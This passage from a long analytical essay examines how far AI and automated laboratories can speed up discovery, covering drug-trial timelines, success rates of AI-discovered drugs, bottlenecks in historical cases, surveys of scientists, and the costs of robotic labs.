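Many drugs spend even longer in human trials. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) reports that clinical development of innovative drugs takes a median of 8.3 years, and that the whole process from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. It also reports that 7.9 per cent of drugs entering Phase 1 are approved. That figure comes from a study of development programmes between 2011 and 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group.

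Other estimates of clinical time differ. OpenAI also cites an average of 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years, for trials in 2014 to 2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008 to 2013. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, gives a median of ten years for 2025. The sources may use different start and end points, so these figures do not show exactly how much development has slowed, but both OpenAI and IQVIA report that it is taking longer.

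Suppose a drug takes 12.5 years in all, 8.3 of them in clinical development. The other 4.2 years cover finding a target, designing the molecule, and testing it in cells and animals. If AI and robots made all of that ten times faster, the total would be

8.3 + 4.2/10 = 8.7 years.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup of the work before trials would make development 1.4 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, development would be at most 1.5 times as fast. For a drug that takes 15 years, including the same 8.3 years in trials, the tenfold speedup would make development about 1.7 times as fast.

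Halving only the clinical part would cut the 12.5 years to 8.35, a slightly larger reduction than making everything before the trials ten times faster.

### What fills the years of testing

Before starting a trial in the United States, a company must apply to the FDA and get approval from an ethics board. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, an essay for Asimov Press, Teslo (2026) describes a lighter system in Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. Sites there can start giving patients the drug about twice as fast, though this estimate comes from informal interviews. She recommends similar rules for most early trials of small molecules in the United States.

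At the end of drug development, the FDA's review of a finished application now takes 9.9 months, down from 26.6 in 1992, according to OpenAI. Even an instant decision would therefore save less than a year.

Companies also have to find patients. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial needed 22 sites to enrol 71 people, about three per site. Software can help by searching medical records for suitable patients, predicting which hospitals will recruit well, and drafting the documents that regulators require. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut clinical timelines by more than 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would shorten the 8.3-year clinical timeline by about 1.7 years, which is more than the low estimate of the time Insilico saved in discovery.

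The gaps between trials also add time. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months in the latest year. For rentosertib, 15 months passed between publishing the Phase 2a results and treating the first Phase 3 patient. Companies use some of this time to study the results, which they could do faster with better software, but they may also have to raise money or negotiate with regulators.

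Follow-up is the hardest part to shorten, because researchers have to wait until the treated and untreated groups differ by more than chance would explain. A trial with two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, by the usual statistical standard, if each group contains about

n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

patients. Here d is the average difference that the drug makes and s is the standard deviation of individual patients' results.

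A trial of nerandomilast, another IPF drug, provides realistic numbers. In *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on placebo lost 258 millilitres of lung capacity in a year, or about 60 millilitres in 12 weeks if the loss is steady. The calculation below assumes that a new drug halves this loss. Its standard deviations are rough estimates from this trial and rentosertib's Phase 2a.

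| Length of trial | Difference (d) | Standard deviation (s) | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 30 ml | 180 ml | 565 |
| 52 weeks | 129 ml | 270 ml | 69 |

The longer trial needs about an eighth as many patients because the benefit has more time to build up. Actual Phase 3 trials are usually larger than this minimum, partly to detect side effects and smaller benefits. The full nerandomilast trial enrolled 1,177 people.

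### Could trials take one year?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects better drugs and better measurements to make trials much shorter. Teslo quotes him telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, "let's say, they will take one year."

This could be partly right, because in the formula a better drug increases d and a more precise measurement reduces s. If a drug stopped the loss of lung capacity completely, the difference after 12 weeks would be 60 millilitres instead of 30, and each group would need 141 patients instead of 565. If a more precise measurement also halved s, each group would need only 35. A 12-week trial of a very good drug could therefore be small. Researchers can also stop a trial early when the benefit is so large that continuing would be unnecessary or unethical.

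Both improvements have limits. Much of the variation comes from real differences between patients, which no instrument can remove. A short trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts, and it can miss harms that take months or years to appear. However well the drug works, doctors also have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

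Teslo mainly objects that Amodei treats a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial as one problem. Even when a company is almost certain that a drug works, it still has to satisfy regulators, recruit patients and ship the drug to hospitals. She also doubts that AI will provide such certainty soon, because it learns mostly from data on cells and animals. It needs more data from people, which come from trials. She therefore wants to speed up both the large trials that confirm whether a drug works and the small early ones that show how it behaves in the body.

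Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

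Osteoporosis shows that trials can be long even when a test has high predictive validity. It is weaker evidence that slow trials have driven companies away, because cheap, effective generic drugs also discourage investment. Teslo supports her case with a study of cancer research, where regulators accept early signs of benefit in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment. The study estimated that each year cut from the time to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

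Such early signs, called surrogate endpoints, are measurements that predict how patients will eventually feel, function or survive. For osteoporosis the obvious one is bone density, which changes long before enough people have broken a bone to show whether a drug works. Establishing it as a trial endpoint took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. AI can search trial data for new markers, but someone has to persuade companies to share the data and regulators to accept the result.

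The blood proteins that changed during rentosertib's Phase 2a trial might eventually serve as early markers in IPF. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with lung function and survival over a much longer period, so the first trials to use a new marker cannot be any shorter.

Amodei's one-year forecast does not fit rentosertib, because the last patient to enroll in Phase 3 will take the drug for a year. The forecast is more plausible for diseases in which a good drug has a large, visible effect within weeks. Even then, companies would have to recruit patients faster and combine phases that they now run one after another. For diseases in which the important events are rare or slow, Teslo has the stronger case, at least until regulators accept good surrogate endpoints.

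### Fewer failures, even if trials stay slow

AI could increase the number of new drugs without shortening trials, by raising the share of candidates that succeed. At a success rate of 7.9 per cent, companies take about 13 candidates into human trials for each approval (1/0.079). At twice that rate they would need about six, which would free patients, doctors and money to test other candidates.

Patients would also have a better chance of getting something that works. Suppose five drugs for one disease enter trials at the same time, and each succeeds or fails independently. At 7.9 per cent, the chance that at least one wins approval is

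1 − (1 − 0.079)⁵ = 34 per cent.

If the success rate doubled, it would be 58 per cent. In many more cases, patients would not have to wait another eight years for a new set of candidates to go through trials.

How much AI could save depends on which phase's success rate it improves. About half of drugs get through Phase 1, 29 per cent of those get through Phase 2, and 58 per cent of those that remain get through Phase 3. If AI raised only the Phase 1 rate, companies would need fewer Phase 1 trials for each approval, but just as many Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials as before. Phase 2 is the first proper test of whether a drug helps patients, and the largest savings would come from choosing drugs that are more likely to do so.

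### The trial record of AI-discovered drugs

So far the improvement is mainly in Phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found success rates of 80 to 90 per cent in Phase 1 and about 40 per cent in Phase 2. ProMarket describes this as a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. BioSpace reports the same rates from the investment research firm PitchBook and says they rest on just ten completed trials, which is probably the number of Phase 2 trials.

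If so, four of ten drugs succeeded, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40 per cent similar to the historical average, while PitchBook considers it an improvement on a current average of 29 per cent. The Phase 1 result is more convincing, because 80 to 90 per cent of two dozen drugs is well above half.

The newest figures are a little lower. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from companies of similar size over the latest three years.

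| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | 80–90% | about 40% | No results | About two dozen molecules; probably ten in Phase 2 |
| Roland | 75% | Same as comparable drugs | Too few to analyse | "Relatively small"; no number given |
| All drugs | about 50% | 29% | 58% | Large industry averages |

Roland also notes that success rates for the industry as a whole did not change from the previous year.

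These results fit Jack Scannell's expectation that AI would help most with chemistry. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to break down too quickly, which helps in Phase 1. Whether it benefits patients depends largely on its target, and for most of the drugs in Roland's group, researchers used AI to design a molecule for a target they already knew. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI chooses better targets, which makes rentosertib an important test of that question.

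PitchBook projects that AI could raise a drug's overall chance of approval from about 8 to 18 per cent. Multiplying success rates of 85 per cent in Phase 1, 40 per cent in Phase 2 and the ordinary 58 per cent in Phase 3 gives about 20 per cent, and regulators reject some of the drugs that pass all three phases. The projection therefore depends on a Phase 2 rate drawn from ten trials and a Phase 3 rate that no group of AI-discovered drugs has yet achieved. With the ordinary Phase 2 rate of 29 per cent, the projected chance of approval would be about 13 per cent.

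IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a larger count from an analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology. In that analysis, 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, but completing a phase does not mean the drug succeeded in it. Companies and analysts disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered, so totals from different sources are hard to compare.

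Drugs that reach trials quickly can still fail. In 2020 Exscientia and its Japanese partner began a Phase 1 trial of DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug in human trials. The exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average they put at about four and a half years. They had dropped the drug by 2022. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in a Phase 2a trial in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. In 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment.

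GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, could also provide a first Phase 3 result for an AI-designed drug. Generate started a Phase 3 trial of it nine months before Insilico Medicine started rentosertib's, which Insilico calls the world's first for a drug from generative AI. Insilico's claim is stronger if it is limited to drugs whose target and molecule both came from AI, because GB-0895 acts on a known target. The two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895 will enrol about 1,600 patients, five times as many as rentosertib's.

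## What limited each case, and which limits AI has moved

Human trials take up most of rentosertib's history. In the other eight cases, some of the delays were in the laboratory, but others came from factories, equipment or a shortage of good ideas.

What counts as a test varies between the cases in the table, and several cycle times are estimates. The ammonia catalyst, the battery and the blue LED came before modern AI, which has since begun to shorten battery ageing tests.

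| Case | Candidates tested | Cycle time | Main thing waited for | What AI did to that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia catalyst | 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs by about 1910 | 16 hours to two days | A reactor that resisted hydrogen, a hydrogen supply and a factory | Left alone (no AI at the time) |
| Lithium-ion battery | No known count | Months for an ageing test | Two matching electrodes, then a product and a factory | Left alone at the time; now shortens some ageing tests |
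| Blue LED | Over 1,500 runs by Amano; 1,100 to 2,500 by Nakamura | A day or less | A way to grow good crystals, in a field most researchers had left | Left alone (no AI at the time) |
| Drug screening | About ten million compounds against bacterial proteins alone | Short in the laboratory, years in patients | Tests that predict results in patients | Mostly left alone |
| Protein structures | 250,000 measured, 260 million predicted | Months to years per measurement | Making, crystallising and measuring the protein | Replaced for many uses |
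| Predicted crystals | 57 targets, 353 recipes | At least seven hours | Experts who could establish what the powders were | Left alone; the software's first count was wrong |
| Cell-free protein | 29,527 recipes in six rounds | 20 to 30 days per round | Preparing ingredients, sharing machines and analysing results | Took over design and much of the analysis; left the handling alone |
| Plasma etching | 84 recipes by the best engineer, about 32 with an algorithm's help | 12 to 120 hours for microscopy | Electron microscopy of each test hole | Shortened, through fewer tests |
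| Rentosertib | 60 to 200 molecules in a typical programme | 12 weeks of treatment in Phase 2a, 52 in Phase 3 | Human trials | Left alone; shortened the work before them |

AI has replaced the slowest step only for protein structures. It shortened that step in etching, but only on a simulated wafer. In the other four recent cases, it mainly changed how people chose candidates and left the slowest step mostly unchanged. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up fields at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its validation bottleneck. Mathematics has moved fastest because a computer can check a formal proof in seconds.

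Nine cases are a small sample, and most are successes. Identifying the main delay also takes judgement when several kinds of work overlap, as they did at BASF.

### When more tests helped

More testing helped when each test was quick and resembled the final use. BASF's small reactors are the best example, and *The convergent laboratory* describes a recent one. The researchers wanted a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. A robot made metal alloy powders, and the team tested 30 of them in two hours in electrode assemblies like those of a working device. They found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks and estimate that conventional work would have taken 60. The scientists also edited the software's model by hand to add what they knew about the chemistry, so robots account for only part of the estimated gain.

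Battery ageing tests and clinical trials closely resemble final use, but they are slow, and running more of them in parallel does not produce the first result sooner. Predicting battery life from early test data helps because it shortens each test.

Antibacterial screening was fast, but the tests were misleading, so ten million of them found very little. Brad Ringeisen, director of the Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing centre in California, told Scientific American that his field fails 90 per cent of the time. He said it can either automate and run far more experiments at the same failure rate, or build a more precise model of the disease. His institute prefers the more precise model, and Scannell and Bosley's calculations suggest that this is usually the better investment.

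Gallium nitride does not fit the pattern. Fast, accurate tests help only if the right candidate is among those tested, and Amano's first 1,500 or so experiments all lacked a layer that the film needed. They failed even though he could quickly check for what he wanted, a smooth, clear film.

### The argument that ideas are the limit

Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences generalizes from cases like this one. He told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited". He thinks most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected previously unconnected parts of the field, while brute force produces only a slightly better drug. Beam has a commercial interest in this view because Lila sells AI scientific reasoning, but the company is also building large laboratories.

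Four of the nine cases led to Nobel Prizes, so they offer a small test of his claim. The battery and the blue LED mostly support it. Chemists knew from 1965 that lithium fits between the layers of titanium disulfide, but nobody proposed such materials as battery electrodes for another eight years. Most researchers working on blue light had chosen the wrong semiconductor. AlphaFold needed decades of measured structures to learn from, as well as clever software. The ammonia catalyst is the clearest exception, because no theory of the time could have picked it.

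History doesn't always show whether a discovery was limited by ideas or by the pace of experiments, because better reasoning and more experiments can substitute for each other. A chemist could have found the right solvent for graphite anodes by reasoning or by running a few hundred routine tests. Once somebody has had the idea behind a discovery, it is easy to say that the idea was what was missing.

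Beam's claim is also about discoveries, and a discovery often needs much more work afterwards. For example, Insilico would still have to treat patients for a year in Phase 3, whatever new ideas it had about scarring.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that thinking takes too little time to be the limit. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is his illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. A better idea can shorten the rest by years if it keeps a laboratory from working in the wrong direction.

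José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Google DeepMind reports that when he described the problem to its AI agent Co-Scientist, the agent returned five possible explanations within two days. The top-ranked explanation was his team's unpublished answer, that the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new species. Having it at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

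AI may be moving the limit that Beam describes. The leading AI models now do better than 24 human experts on TasteVal, a test of experimental design summarised in *No. 030* (Torres, 2026), and the models' scores roughly tripled in less than a year. The test does not measure whether they can choose a problem worth years of work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 leading models produced very similar hypotheses when given open-ended questions in two natural sciences. If laboratories all use similar models, they may test similar ideas.

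R&D World reports an intermediate view from Google scientist Annalisa Pawlosky, who says the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) also indicates that this choice still matters, reporting that human experts decided which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses got laboratory time.

### Would a robot have noticed penicillin?

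In 1928 Alexander Fleming saw that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria near the mould had died. Critics of automated laboratories doubt that a machine would have discovered penicillin this way. A robot that scored each dish by how well its bacteria grew would have recorded this one as a failure and gone on to the next dish.

Bisht and colleagues give a similar example. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal whose diffraction pattern had a fivefold symmetry that was impossible under accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think an AI model trained on the literature would probably have discarded the pattern as an error. They also cite a study of simulated research in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made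 them drop a hypothesis.

Software is more likely to catch a surprise if it appears in the property being scored. BASF's Swedish ore gave a high yield of ammonia, which was what the chemists were measuring, so any program selecting for yield would have picked it out. Amano's discovery with the electron beam was more like that of penicillin. His zinc-doped samples glowed more brightly under the beam but did not become p-type, so software that scored them only on conductivity would have recorded them as failures and missed the clue.

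Software could detect more unexpected results if it predicted every measurement, not only the one it was optimizing, and alerted a person when a result was far from the prediction. It could still detect only what the laboratory's instruments record. The A-Lab also mistakenly reported ordinary mixtures as new compounds, so a laboratory that looked harder for surprises would need to do more checking.

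Automated experiments can also improve the ideas that researchers test, because a robot can record every failed reaction, and journals rarely publish them. Bisht and colleagues describe a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures that was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites.

### Quick answers and different questions

Ceder argues, in reply to people who stress ideas, that getting answers quickly keeps researchers engaged and leads them to ask different questions. Nakamura's work supports this, because he based each morning's change to the reactor on the previous afternoon's result and could hardly have planned the whole series in advance.

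There is some evidence that AI helps individual scientists but narrows the range of topics that science covers (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*). A later version of the paper, cited by Bisht and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful.

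These results are about AI in general, not fast laboratories, so they don't refute Ceder. A self-driving laboratory could produce data on a neglected topic, but it could also keep its owners to the kinds of experiment its robots can already do.

### What 637 scientists reported

The most direct recent evidence on what scientists are waiting for is the survey by Codreanu and colleagues of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. In it, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

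According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告：AI让科研假设变得“廉价”，实验环节成新瓶颈* (2026), the survey asked scientists to compare their backlog with three years earlier. About 44 per cent also said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common main constraint, but only 24 per cent of all the scientists, and 30 per cent of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named them.

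The sample was not random. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. If a sample of this size had been random, the 41 per cent would be accurate to within about four points either way, and chance could not explain the gap between 41 and 25.

A survey like this can show what scientists think has changed, but not that AI caused the change, because a backlog can also grow when a laboratory loses staff or money. The answers depend on memory, since few people count the hypotheses they have not tested. The survey did not measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good, as Codreanu confirmed to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, because scientists bothered to put them in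 the queue.

A growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't necessarily slow discovery. DeepTech深科技 gives the example of a group that used to have ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI it has 100 and tests ten, which leaves 90 untested but lets the group choose the ten it ranks highest. If the new ideas are as good on average as the old ones, and the group's ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with their true value, the average tested idea rises from about 0.1 to about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the ranking is no better than chance, having more ideas to choose from doesn't raise the average value of those tested.

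Chat records show how scientists use AI without relying on their memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. This fits the view that AI has sped up desk work more than laboratory work, but chat records cannot show how long anyone waited for an experiment.

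Measurements of discoveries themselves would be better evidence, but MIT has said it has "no confidence" in the data of a widely discussed 2024 paper that reported such measurements, according to a note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that AI had greatly increased the number of new materials found at a large company.

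### Money raised for automated laboratories

Investors and governments are paying for far more laboratory capacity. Periodic Labs, a Californian company seeking better superconductors, started with $300 million in September 2025. Its co-founder Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, argues in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) that AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory. Radical AI, a New York company developing new materials, raised $55 million in 2025. Investors valued Lila Sciences at $8.5 billion by about the middle of 2026.

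The US government's Genesis Mission aims to connect AI models with the automated facilities and data of the national laboratories. Scientific American reports that it is backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. One part, a $47 million robotic system from Ginkgo Bioworks, opened at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025. Separately, the National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of laboratories, according to Google DeepMind. The foundation also gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for a laboratory where researchers can order proteins remotely.

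AI companies are also building their own laboratories. Google DeepMind has one inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and DeepTech深科技 cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has set one up in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Experiments run and products delivered

Figures for experiments are harder to compare, because many describe plans or maximum capacity. The Northwestern laboratory plans to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. If the grant covered all the costs, each protein would cost about $67. Carnegie Mellon University's shared laboratory has 60,000 square feet and over 80 major instruments, but these numbers describe its size, not its output. Recursion's figure of 2.2 million experiments a week is a maximum. The A-Lab's average rate over a year and a half was about a fifth of its rate during the 17-day run it published, so a laboratory's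 best weeks are a poor guide to its yearly total.

The new laboratories have so far produced mainly early results. *The convergent laboratory*, which has co-authors from Lila, credits the company with mRNA therapies that outperform existing commercial candidates and with better catalysts for making hydrogen. Lila also says it developed an experimental cancer treatment for about 1 per cent of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American notes that this claim comes from a company case study and that nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The drug company Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster. All of these still need human trials or scale-up.

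Expecting more from companies this young would be unreasonable. Even neodymium magnets took two years to go from discovery to production, and Periodic Labs announced itself little more than a year ago. A fairer test is whether, over the next few years, independent laboratories can reproduce the new materials and manufacturers want them.

### Costs that remain when robots do the work

*Scaling Science* (2026) lists several limits that faster reasoning cannot remove. Experiments use up samples and instrument time, reactions take time to run, and living cultures take time to grow.

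The A-Lab's four furnaces hold 32 samples. Heating takes about seven hours, so three full loads a day would come to 96 samples, but the laboratory finished only 21 a day in its published run. Furnaces need time to cool, samples that share one need the same temperature, and the rest of the line has to keep up. A second set of furnaces would double the theoretical capacity, but each sample would still need about seven hours of heating.

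Expensive machines have a low cost per test only if they run many tests. If the $47 million Ginkgo system lasts ten years, the equipment would cost about $13 per test at 1,000 tests a day and about $1.30 at 10,000, excluding staff, power and ingredients. James Zou, who builds virtual automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that physical ones can be prohibitively expensive and can mostly run only certain kinds of chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

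Materials can cost more than labour. Lysate and DNA made up most of the cost of the best cell-free recipe, and a robot uses as much of them per reaction as a person would. In etching, automating the engineer's choices saves money only by reducing the number of tests.

Robots also need people to repair them and to fill gaps between machines. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so that a robot could press its start button. The Innovative Genomics Institute's $1 million automated system for studying the microbes in cows' stomachs still needs one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

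Checking AI output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output. For someone who saves the average of about seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Checking a proposed drug or material takes a laboratory experiment, which has to wait its turn with the other experiments.

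Some delays occur outside the laboratory. Blekhman estimates that a research grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and approvals for work with animals or patients add more time. He describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, that designs a drug with AI and has experimental data on it within 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. It therefore pays for staff and equipment before it knows which drug it will test.
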